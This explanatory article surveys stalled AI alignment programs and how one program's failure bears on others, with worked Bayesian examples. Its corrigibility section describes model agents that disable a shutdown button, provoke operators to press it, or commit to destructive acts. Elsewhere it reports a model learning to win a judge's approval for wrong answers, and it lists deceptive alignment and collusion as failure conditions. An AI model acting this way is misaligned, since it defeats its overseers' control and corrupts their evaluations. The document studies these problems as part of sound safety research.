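# What failed or stalled AI alignment research programs reveal about other approaches

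## Which alignment research programs failed or stalled?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a modern AI model instead of writing out its behavior. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to reinforce outputs that look good, but developers cannot tell from the finished numbers what the model will do in a new situation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on the problem, wants models to be helpful and honest, but it expects present training methods to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough.

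An alignment research program is a line of work in which one or more groups pursue a shared goal with a shared method and shared assumptions about why the method should work. Several of the best-known programs have stalled, ended or changed course since 2013.

Researchers choose between programs partly by tractability, meaning how much progress they can expect from a given amount of further effort. A problem may have a solution that is hard to find. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and came back to run it in 2026, says it is very likely that every behavior of a neural network has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior was. Tractability also depends on who is available to do the work. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued that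 good engineers could make progress on its newer projects, whereas previously only an unusual sort of mathematician had been able to help.

### Four programs and the hopes behind them

MIRI's theoretical work is the oldest of the four. In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back public outreach and put mathematics first. It reasoned that any mathematician with the right background can work on a clearly stated problem, whether or not they worry about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, described the strategy that October in Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said MIRI would gather people who could map out all the theoretical problems "between here and there", and raise money to fund them.

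The resulting program, agent foundations, attempts to describe mathematically how an ideal agent reasons, decides and accepts correction from its operators (corrigibility). MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives the aim as clearing up confusion so that later developers can see the problem properly, and compares the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone understands Newtonian mechanics. MIRI did not expect the theorems to be blueprints. In 2017 it added a second, mostly unpublished line of work, which looked for a way of building AI that was transparent from the start, to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn.

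Debate and iterated amplification both date from 2018 and belong to prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built with existing machine-learning methods. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each debater can attack one step of the other's argument, then one step within that step, until the dispute is small enough for a human to check. Proponents hope that true claims are easier to defend in such a debate than false ones, which would let a person supervise a system much more capable than they are. In iterated amplification, people split a hard question into easier ones, answer those with AI help, and use the combined answers to train the next system, which then helps with harder questions.

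ARC first worked on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows, even where humans cannot check the answer. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) retells a standard example in which a model predicts what a bank's security camera will show. A burglar tampers with the camera, and the model correctly predicts normal-looking footage, although its internal activity may represent the burglary. The problem is how to extract that information. ARC's later work seeks heuristic explanations, which are formal but unproved arguments for why a network behaves as it does, precise enough for a computer to use. ARC hopes to use such explanations to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, without ever having to observe it doing so.

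Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network to explain its behavior. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the raw activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite this activity as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that humans can understand. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly survey of technical AI safety, describes the hope as splitting a model's activity into its atomic parts, then searching them for deception and other misbehavior.

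### Five outcomes that people call failure

The word "failure" covers at least five different outcomes here, and a researcher working on something else should react differently to each.

A program can stall when researchers find **an obstruction**, a proof or convincing example that its method cannot work as proposed. Debate is the clearest case of the four. In 2020 Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, described obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. The debate protocols of the time could not handle them. But an obstruction applies only to a particular class of methods, and theorists have since revised where this one applies. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the current limit with an example. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and a debater asserts that 66 of them do. If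 the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are misdescribed, and an opponent who checks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false entry. If the debater asserts that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false entry could change the answer, so the opponent must check all 50. The paper's protocol lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

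Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that the debaters can query but whose workings they cannot use, so an obstacle remains for fragile arguments.

Debate also had a poor experimental record, but this has partly improved, so it is better described as stalled and then restarted than as failed. Early trials with human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports training a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. With a critic arguing against it, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and then held. The critic's replies had to stay short, because otherwise it won almost every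 time through length alone.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract readable features from language models, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved effort away from them in March 2025, after a simpler method, linear probes, beat them on a proxy task. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect one property. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. This negative result is limited to particular tasks, and the comparison could come out differently on another one.

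MIRI cited slow progress relative to the expected arrival of advanced AI when it gave up on its 2017 line of research, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), and again when it parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024. MIRI based neither decision on a proof that the goal was out of reach. The verdict therefore depends on a forecast, and someone who expected advanced AI decades later could see the same results and continue the work.

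**The people or the money left.** The 2024 departure is also an example, but only of people leaving. MIRI (2024) projected that it would end that year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. The researchers planned to continue independently. We can learn a good deal from their departure about what MIRI's leaders expected from the work, but almost nothing new about the mathematics.

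Some programs were absorbed into other work. Iterated amplification's central step, breaking a hard question into easier ones, is also central to debate, and by 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, had proposed a way to combine the two. ELK was similarly absorbed into ARC's later work. ARC now works mainly on what it calls the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that, for any type of network, one can estimate average behavior from the network's internal numbers at least as well as by running it on random inputs. A researcher at ARC reports an algorithm that beats random sampling for one simple type of network. The part of the agenda closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an output looks good for the usual reasons. ARC has mostly set it aside, and according to the same researcher, nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

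ARC's current program has not failed in any of the five ways, but it has a known vulnerability. In the worst case, ARC needs every possible behavior of a network to have an explanation, so a behavior without one could block the program.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | MIRI makes mathematical research its priority |
| 2014 | MIRI publishes its agent foundations agenda |
| 2017 | MIRI begins its search for new foundations for AI |
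| 2018 | Researchers propose debate and iterated amplification |
| 2020 | Barnes describes obfuscated arguments; MIRI gives up on its 2017 line as its main effort |
| 2021 | ARC publishes its report on eliciting latent knowledge |
| 2022 | Debate trials with human debaters disappoint; ARC turns to heuristic explanations |
| 2023 | Researchers use SAEs to find readable features in language models |
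| June 2024 | The agent foundations team leaves MIRI |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind's team moves effort away from SAEs |
| 2025 | A new debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments for one class of problems |
| 2026 | Christiano returns to ARC; debate training reduces cheating in Kenton and colleagues' experiment |

### Who decides that a program has failed

The bluntest assessments of these programs came from people who worked on them. MIRI assessed its own research, Barnes had been working on debate, and the Google DeepMind team had been building SAEs. Insiders know the most, and outsiders could hardly have judged MIRI's work at all, because from 2018 MIRI kept most new research private by default. It also conceded that the evidence for its kind of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

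Insiders also have reasons to stay hopeful. In a post he also used to recruit staff, Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and argues that the bet is still excellent because success would reduce the risk from AI so much. He adds that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. That is a more checkable commitment than most programs have made.

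Rivals start from different assumptions about what an adequate solution looks like. Christiano regards the most ambitious kind of mechanistic interpretability as close to ARC's own agenda but still thinks ARC's version is significantly more likely to work. A rival's assessment of an active program can also go out of date quickly. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* criticized ARC's approach, but someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that they thought the organization had "much clearer answers" to most of the questions than a year earlier.

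A known flaw can count in a program's favor when a funder is deciding what the next grant would buy. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers every existing debate protocol insufficient in some way, and it lists improving them among the problems it wants researchers to work on. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), its alignment team announced that it aimed to "dramatically scale up" work on debate.

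Another test, used in surveys of the field, is whether anyone is still publishing. Arb Research moves inactive agendas to a section called the Graveyard. Its review of the year to November 2025 still listed agent foundations, debate, heuristic explanations and sparse autoencoders as active. The entry for sparse autoencoders and related methods lists 44 outputs, more than any other interpretability agenda, in the same year that Google DeepMind's team turned away from them. The entry for "pragmatic" interpretability, a lighter approach that relies on probes and proxy tasks, lists three. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Publication also lags behind decisions, so some of the 44 projects were probably under way before March 2025.

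## When is one program's failure evidence about another?

One program's failure counts against another only if the same difficulty could stop both. For example, people may be unable to check the work of AI systems much more capable than they are, which would be a shared obstacle for all methods that train on human judgments. An error in one method's mathematics would hurt only that method. Outsiders usually do not know which kind of difficulty stopped a program, so they have to estimate the probability that it was a shared one.

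### A worked example

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle makes alignment hard, and call this hypothesis H. Program B, which is still running, has a 5% chance of success if H is true and a 50% chance if H is false, or 27.5% overall. Program A has just failed. Assume that A and B are independent given H, so if we already knew whether the obstacle existed, A's result wouldn't change our estimate of B's chances. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real program.

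Bayes' rule gives the new probability of H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

What matters is how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false.

Suppose A was well run and had a 0.05 chance of succeeding if H is true, meaning the obstacle exists, and a 0.4 chance if H is false. Its chance of failing was therefore 0.95 with the obstacle and 0.6 without it. If the probability of H was 0.5 beforehand, A's failure raises it to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.3), or 61.3%. If B has a 0.05 chance of succeeding when H is true and a 0.5 chance when H is false, its overall chance of success is now 0.613 × 0.05 + 0.387 × 0.5, or about 22.4%.

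Now suppose A was a tiny project with only a 0.1 chance of success even without the obstacle. Its chance of failure was 0.95 with the obstacle and 0.9 without it, so we learn very little from its failure, and B's chance of success falls only to about 26.9%.

Finally, suppose A's researchers work out why it failed, and the cause looks like an obstacle that B shares. If this finding has probability 0.6 when H is true and 0.05 when H is false, it is 12 times as probable under H, and B's chance of success falls to about 8.5%.

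| What we learn about A | Probability if H | Probability if not H | New probability of H | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% | 27.5% |
| A was well run and failed | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61.3% | 22.4% |
| A was tiny and failed | 0.95 | 0.9 | 51.4% | 26.9% |
| A failed, with a diagnosed shared obstacle | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92.3% | 8.5% |
| A was well run and failed, and a search found no shared obstacle | 0.35 | 0.55 | 38.9% | 32.5% |

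The diagnosis lowers B's chance of success almost four times as much as the failure of a well-run program does on its own. Ambitious research usually fails anyway, and A had a 60% chance of failing even without a shared obstacle. If the obstacle had made A's success impossible, A's failure alone would still have left B with a 21.9% chance of success. It would take six independent failures like A's to lower B's chance below where the one diagnosis puts it.

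But a diagnosis is this informative only if researchers rarely make it by mistake. People whose project has failed may find it easier to blame the problem than their own approach. If they would report a shared obstacle 30% of the time when none exists, instead of 5%, the same report lowers B's chance of success only to 20%. A proof is more useful than an opinion because others can check whether B satisfies the proof's assumptions. For instance, Li and colleagues' black-box limit on debate might not apply to a method that uses how people reach their judgments.

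The last row of the table follows from the rows for the well-run program and the diagnosis. If H is true, a well-run A fails with probability 0.95. The probability that it fails with a diagnosis is 0.6, which leaves 0.35 for failure without one. The same subtraction gives 0.55 if H is false. A failure with no diagnosis is more likely in a world without the obstacle, so it raises B's chance to 32.5%. The earlier figure of 22.4% is the average of 8.5% and 32.5%, weighted by how likely each is, and is the right estimate for someone who knows about the failure but not the reasons. The absence of a diagnosis is evidence only if someone competent looked for a shared obstacle and would have reported it.

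Many arguments over whether a failure generalizes are disagreements about these inputs. For example, Christiano's objection to generalizing from MIRI can be read as a claim about which row applies.

### Hard problem or bad approach?

The example makes the obstacle all or nothing, but a problem can also just need more work than anyone has done. In the model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a problem has a threshold, D. Spending D resources solves it, and spending less achieves nothing. When we do not know even the order of magnitude of D, a convenient rough assumption is that every doubling of total effort is equally likely to reach the threshold, within some plausible range. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

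ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If we have spent z without success, and know nothing else, we have learned only that D is greater than z.

This lets us judge whether a failed program was "tiny". Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being solvable and, if it is solvable, is equally likely to need 1–10, 10–100 or 100–1,000 person-years of work. Ten person-years without success would lower the chance that it is solvable to 40%, and a hundred would lower it to 25%. A group that spent three person-years on such a problem has barely tested whether it is solvable.

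The threshold model has one source of uncertainty. The model in Wu (2026), *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, has two, because a failure might mean that the approach was flawed or that the problem is hard. A researcher can think up new approaches at a cost and divides effort among them. Each approach is either sound or flawed, independently of the others. A flawed approach never works, while a sound one produces a breakthrough at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The researcher cannot observe which approaches are sound or how hard the problem is.

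Suppose the researcher tries one approach without success, sets it aside, and then fails with another. The second failure makes the problem look harder, so the earlier failure becomes weaker evidence against the first approach, which might be sound but slow. In one of Wu's examples, each approach starts with a 75% chance of being sound, and a sound approach solves an easy problem twice as fast as a hard one. The second failure then raises the chance that the first approach is sound from about 41% to 43%. But the expected rate of success from working on it falls slightly, from 0.518 to 0.516 breakthroughs per unit of time. Wu shows that this rate always falls, even when the approach becomes more likely to be sound.

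The best strategy in this model is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If the difficulty were known, the researcher would never return to an approach after dropping it. So dropping a program and later restarting it, as happened with debate, doesn't necessarily mean either decision was a mistake.

In Wu's model, work on a flawed approach gives no information about how hard the problem is, since it would fail whether the problem is easy or hard. As a researcher keeps failing with the same few approaches, it eventually becomes most likely that all of them are flawed, and the estimate of the problem's difficulty gradually returns to its initial value. Twenty years of failure by one misconceived program can therefore be weaker evidence about its rivals than a few years would have been.

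The main limitation of Wu's basic model for our purposes is that it treats each approach as sound or flawed independently of the others. The approaches share only the speed at which sound ones work. A shared obstacle like the one in the worked example would make many approaches flawed together, so these results probably understate how strongly one approach's failure can count against another.

### When a failure should raise the estimate for a rival

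There is reason to become more optimistic about B if a search rules out a shared obstacle, or if A fails and the two programs rest on opposite assumptions. Suppose A has a 40% chance of working if assumption X is true and no chance otherwise, while B has a 50% chance if X is false and no chance otherwise. If X is 50% likely to be true, B's chance of working is 25%. When A fails, X becomes less likely and B's chance rises to about 31%. Klein and Rady (2011), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, analyze a game with this structure, in which two players each choose between a safe option and a risky one, and good prospects for one player's risky option mean worse prospects for the other's.

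Real programs are rarely such clean opposites. MIRI's 2017 search for a replacement for gradient descent comes close to being the opposite of prosaic alignment, which assumes that we can do without one. But MIRI's failure to find a replacement does not show that we can do without one, because both programs could fail. To count A's failure in B's favor, we need a reason to think that at least one of the two programs' assumptions is true.

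People and lessons can also move from A to B, which breaks the worked example's independence assumption because A's end then changes what B can do. After a well-run A fails, B's chance of success without the obstacle would have to rise from 50% to about 63% to bring its overall chance back to 27.5%. That is a large improvement for a few new colleagues to make, but a lesson that saves B from the same dead end might be enough.

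Some evidence from medicine suggests that failed projects produce knowledge that others can use. *The Value of Failures in Pharmaceutical R&D* uses patent citations to trace how knowledge flows between drug projects. Patents from failed projects received fewer citations than patents from successful ones, but more than patents with no clinical or preclinical information attached. Citations are a crude measure, since a patent can cite an earlier one even if its inventors learned little from it. Still, this ordering is what we would expect if a recorded failure is more useful to others than no result.

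### The chance that B works and the value of working on it

A funder deciding whether to support B needs to know both how likely B is to succeed and whether its success would make a difference. Suppose that either A or B would be enough to solve the problem. Before A's result comes in, the chance that A fails and B succeeds is 17.4%. If a well-run A then fails, B is less likely to work than before, with a 22.4% chance, but its success would now certainly make a difference. If extra effort raises B's chance of success in proportion to its current level, that effort is worth about 29% more than before A's result. If A's failure is instead traced to an obstacle that B shares, B's chance is 8.5%, and the same effort is worth only about half as much as before A's result.

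Other people's spending matters too. Owen Cotton-Barratt, building on the threshold model, estimates the value of an extra dollar of research as roughly

(V / R) × p / ln(y/z)

V is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. The three parts correspond to scale (V), neglectedness (1/R) and tractability (p / ln(y/z)). His example is nuclear fusion, with $5 billion in yearly spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. This gives about $22 of benefit per extra dollar. The inputs are made up, but the exercise shows how research can be an excellent investment despite a 50% chance of failing after a hundredfold increase in total spending.

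Learning that a problem needs much more work usually changes the answer by less than a factor of ten, because of the logarithm. Learning that the problem is probably impossible can change it by much more, because p can fall almost to zero. An unexplained failure mostly suggests that more work is needed, but a diagnosed obstacle may be evidence that B cannot work at all.

The formula also implies that a failure can create an opportunity if other funders overreact. In the worked example, the failure alone of a well-run A lowers B's chance of success by just under a fifth. If other funders then cut their spending on B by a fifth, the next dollar would be worth roughly as much as before. After the diagnosis, they would have to cut spending by about 69% to have the same effect. Cotton-Barratt thinks his assumptions could put an estimate off by a factor of two or three, so the formula is too imprecise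 to detect a change of one fifth in a real field. It is more useful as a reminder that a drop in B's chance of success doesn't always mean a funder should put less into it.

### How much do real alignment methods overlap?

This depends on knowing which obstacles A and B share. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to work out which obstacles seven alignment techniques share. They were interested in defense in depth, which means using several protections so that one can hold when another fails. If ten protections each fail independently 10% of the time, all ten will fail in one case in ten billion. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they will fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

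Dung and Mai list seven conditions under which a technique might fail to provide safety:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of the safe method.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behavior.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment).
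- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways.

They then went through the techniques one by one and judged, from the literature and their own reasoning, whether each condition would be a problem. They ran no experiments. Their table of results gives these counts:

| Technique | What it does | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
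|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Trains a model on human ratings of its answers | 5 | 0 |
| RLAIF | Uses an AI's ratings, guided by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Trains models to argue before a judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Finds and changes the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
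| Iterated amplification | Trains models on answers that people assemble with AI help | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Proposes an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals | 1 | 2 |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training (RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization) have almost the same weaknesses, and Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these alone is risky. Dangerous generalization is the most widely shared failure condition, and threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering have only this condition in common in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They also argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can deserve priority over a more reliable one whose weaknesses are common. This is another reason to keep funding a program with unusual weaknesses after its chance of success has fallen.

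These judgments are fragile, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their text and table sometimes disagree. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in the table. If the text is right, its count of failure modes doubles from two to four, which weakens their case that it is one of the two most promising techniques on paper. They also call capability jumps a failure mode for Scientist AI in the text, but put a question mark in the table. Some entries will need revising as evidence comes in. Dung and Mai gave debate a question mark for cost partly because they knew of no leading model trained with it, but Kenton and colleagues have since used it to train a Gemini model.

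The larger problem is that the table only counts shared weaknesses. To use it in Bayes' rule, we would also need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails when that condition holds. A technique with one near-certain weakness is worse than one with five remote ones. The seven conditions also leave out difficulties that only a few methods share, such as an obstacle to breaking up hard questions, which would threaten both debate and iterated amplification. The table has no entry for agent foundations or ARC's heuristic explanations, and its only entry for interpretability is representation engineering, so sparse autoencoders are not assessed separately.

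Drug companies can judge overlap more easily, because they can see which disease a rival's drug was meant to treat and which biological target it acted on. Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) followed more than 10,000 projects in mid-stage (phase II) clinical trials between 1997 and 2014. When a rival drug with the same disease and the same target failed, the rate at which companies ended their own projects rose by 109% over roughly the next six months. If the rival shared only the target, the rate rose by 17%. If it shared only the disease, the rate did not change on average, perhaps partly because a rival's exit also leaves more of the market to the remaining companies.

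Alignment programs share a goal, much as drug companies may work on the same disease, so the closest comparison is between companies that shared a disease and differed in whether their drugs shared a target. By that analogy, another program's failure is a poor reason to give up if the two programs share only a goal, and a much better one if they also share a mechanism. Even then, most of the drug companies carried on, since only about 1.2% of projects ended in a typical quarter. Phase II failures had no significant effect on projects in late-stage (phase III) trials, where companies had more results of their own to go on. Krieger's estimates don't show whether the companies that quit were right to.

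## Why did MIRI's technical research stall?

MIRI had two research programs that people often confuse. Agent foundations was mostly public and continued at MIRI until 2024. In 2017, MIRI began a second, mostly private program to find a way to build AI without gradient descent. When MIRI wrote in December 2020 that a project had "largely failed", it meant the 2017 program. Some readers thought MIRI was giving up on agent foundations too, but a staff member explained that only the newer work was being cut back.

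Outsiders can learn much more from agent foundations than from the 2017 program, for which we have little beyond MIRI's own account. Agent foundations produced definitions, theorems and failed proposals that anyone can check.

### What agent foundations was for

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains the aim of MIRI's research through the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play by searching the tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is too large for any computer to build, but without the idea of a tree it would be hard to say why a practical chess program should play well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation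 for general intelligence.

MIRI's list of open problems included how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should evaluate actions it will not take, and how it should handle uncertainty about mathematics. MIRI chose problems it thought researchers could make progress on immediately. This was a sensible way to start a field, but it did not guarantee that the solutions would apply to the AI systems people went on to build.

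### Trusting a successor

One of the problems is how an AI system can trust a more capable successor that it builds, or a rewritten version of itself. The system can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because then the successor would be no more capable than the system. So it needs a general reason to trust the successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version of this problem in 2013.

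Suppose the parent and successor both reason in a formal system T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and each acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent would like to argue that the successor will only do what T proves safe, that whatever T proves is true, and therefore that whatever the successor does will be safe.

To trust the successor's proofs, the parent needs T to prove that whatever T proves is true. In particular, T must prove □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ" and φ says that some action is safe. But Löb's theorem says that T can prove □φ → φ only if T already proves φ. To see why, assume T proves □φ → φ, and take a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Any system strong enough for basic arithmetic contains such self-referential sentences.

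1. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then φ", because that is what L says. T can also verify that it has proved L, so it proves φ. T can follow this reasoning too, so T proves □L → □φ.
2. We assumed that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is just L, so T has proved L.
4. T can verify that it has proved L, which gives □L. By step 2, T proves φ.

The parent can therefore trust a successor's proof that an action is safe only if the parent could already prove this itself. If we tried to fix this limit by letting the system assume that all its own proofs are correct, it could prove anything, including that dangerous actions are safe.

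We could instead give the parent a stronger system, T+1, which adds the assumption that T's proofs are reliable. The parent could then trust a successor that uses T, but that successor couldn't trust another one like itself. Each generation would lose a level, so a chain that started ten levels up would end after ten successors.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes two ways that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found around this decline. Both allow an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power, but both have strange side effects. In one, each agent's trust depends on a number not encoding a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as standard set theory. The agent can check this for any particular number but can't prove it for all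 numbers at once. The first agent ends up proving that set theory does contain a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. The other uses an unknown number that drops by one with each generation, and it is unclear what this number would mean to a real agent.

Weaver's own approach supplements provability with "assertibility", which lets a system affirm its own soundness in a certain sense. Work on the obstacle has continued. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences, and presents two logics that avoid this.

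It is unclear how much the obstacle matters for real AI. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practical systems would mostly rely on uncertain reasoning, but they noted that many of the same difficulties appear in early probabilistic logics. Developers could also keep a system's basic learning algorithm fixed, so that however much the system learns, it never has to approve a redesign of its own reasoning. Either way, Löb's theorem rules out one very strong kind of guarantee, but it does not show that safe self-improvement is impossible.

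### An off switch that the agent leaves alone

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a shutdown button as a small test case for accepting correction. In their model, an agent takes one action, sees whether its operators have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. The operators have written a normal utility function, U_N, which scores outcomes and may contain mistakes. They also have a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

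- shuts down if they press the button;
- does not try to stop them from pressing it;
- does not press it or get them to press it;
- builds only subsystems and successors that also obey the button;
- otherwise does what U_N rewards.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the operators press it half the time, normal work is worth 10, and shutting down is worth 4. The agent expects to score 7. If it loses 1 point by disabling the button, it will still score 9, so it disables the button. If shutting down is worth 16 instead, the agent expects 13 and would score 16 by making sure somebody presses the button. It might even do harm to provoke the operators into pressing the button.

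Utility indifference, an idea from Stuart Armstrong, tries to remove both incentives by compensating the agent after a press. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the compensation for a first action a is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

where E is the expected value. After a press the agent scores U_S + f(a), which on average equals what it would have expected from U_N without a press. It will therefore pay nothing just to make a press more or less likely. It also still shuts down when told to, because its second action can no longer change f(a), so the best it can do is maximize U_S.

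But the compensation has side effects. Suppose the agent is writing software to control construction machinery. Normal work is worth 10, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would reduce that by 0.01. If they don't obey it, they keep running after a press and U_S falls by 1,000. The numbers are illustrative, but the result follows from a theorem in the paper.

| Software the agent writes | Score without a press | U_S after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
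|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent lets the machines ignore the button because its compensation grows by as much as the damage they would do after a press. It therefore won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to prevent that damage.

The paper's other example is a coin toss. The agent scores 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. Suppose it can build a tiny arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N without a press is 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and the compensation raises the agent's score to 10. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, even if doing so lowers its score by 4. It behaves as if a commitment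 to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. An agent that can't reach its button could get the same benefit by committing to do something destructive after bad news, so that the operators press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues thought that a better theory of counterfactuals might solve the coin problem. They considered the machinery problem harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. The requirements also conflict with each other, because an agent that acts only to maximize U_N until somebody presses the button has no reason to devote resources to preparing for a press.

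Later proposals had similar trouble. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a rule under which the agent treats the chance that the button is pressed as fixed, say at 25%. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if it hits. The agent then acts as if it had cut the chance of impact to 25%. Under another rule, the agent looks for an action that is still the best one given how likely that action makes a button press. There may be no such action in the asteroid case, and the agent would then switch back and forth between plans.

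The most encouraging result on the list is Armstrong and Laurent Orseau's finding that Q-learning, a standard method for training agents by reward, does not teach an agent to avoid interruptions. The method values each situation as if the agent will always be free to take the best action next, so interruptions don't lower the estimate. But they assumed that the agent can't modify itself, so their result doesn't address the requirement that utility indifference had most clearly failed to meet.

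This is good evidence against particular ways of combining two utility functions, but much weaker evidence about AI systems that learn their behavior from data and have no explicit utility function. Soares and colleagues expected that a successful account of corrigibility would probably look nothing like their framework. But it also seemed to them that any project or method that can't produce corrigible agents should be given up for that reason alone.

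### Logical induction

Agent foundations also produced a theoretical success. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it believes. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, the reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly put the chance at about 10%, but the theory rules that out. The 2014 agenda included the question of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign such probabilities.

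*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements as market prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a separate, slower process keeps proving theorems. Traders can buy and sell at these prices, using any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The main theorem is that an algorithm can meet this standard.

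This condition forces the reasoner to notice patterns. Suppose it kept pricing claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader could sell one share for each digit and pay out a dollar on about one in ten, making an average profit of 20 cents per share forever. A logical inductor can't allow that, so its price must settle near 10 cents, as long as there is no quick way to predict the digits. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that researchers have wanted from this kind of reasoning. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow.

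One result about logical inductors is relevant to the problem of trusting a successor. A logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones, without running into a paradox. This is a probabilistic form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem makes so difficult for formal proof. But it covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, so we would still need to know whether a successor with a different design will act safely.

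The algorithm is also far from usable. It wastes computing resources, it does not choose actions or decide what to think about, and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to apply. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that how it updates its beliefs is not very transparent, which is a disadvantage for a research program meant to understand good reasoning.

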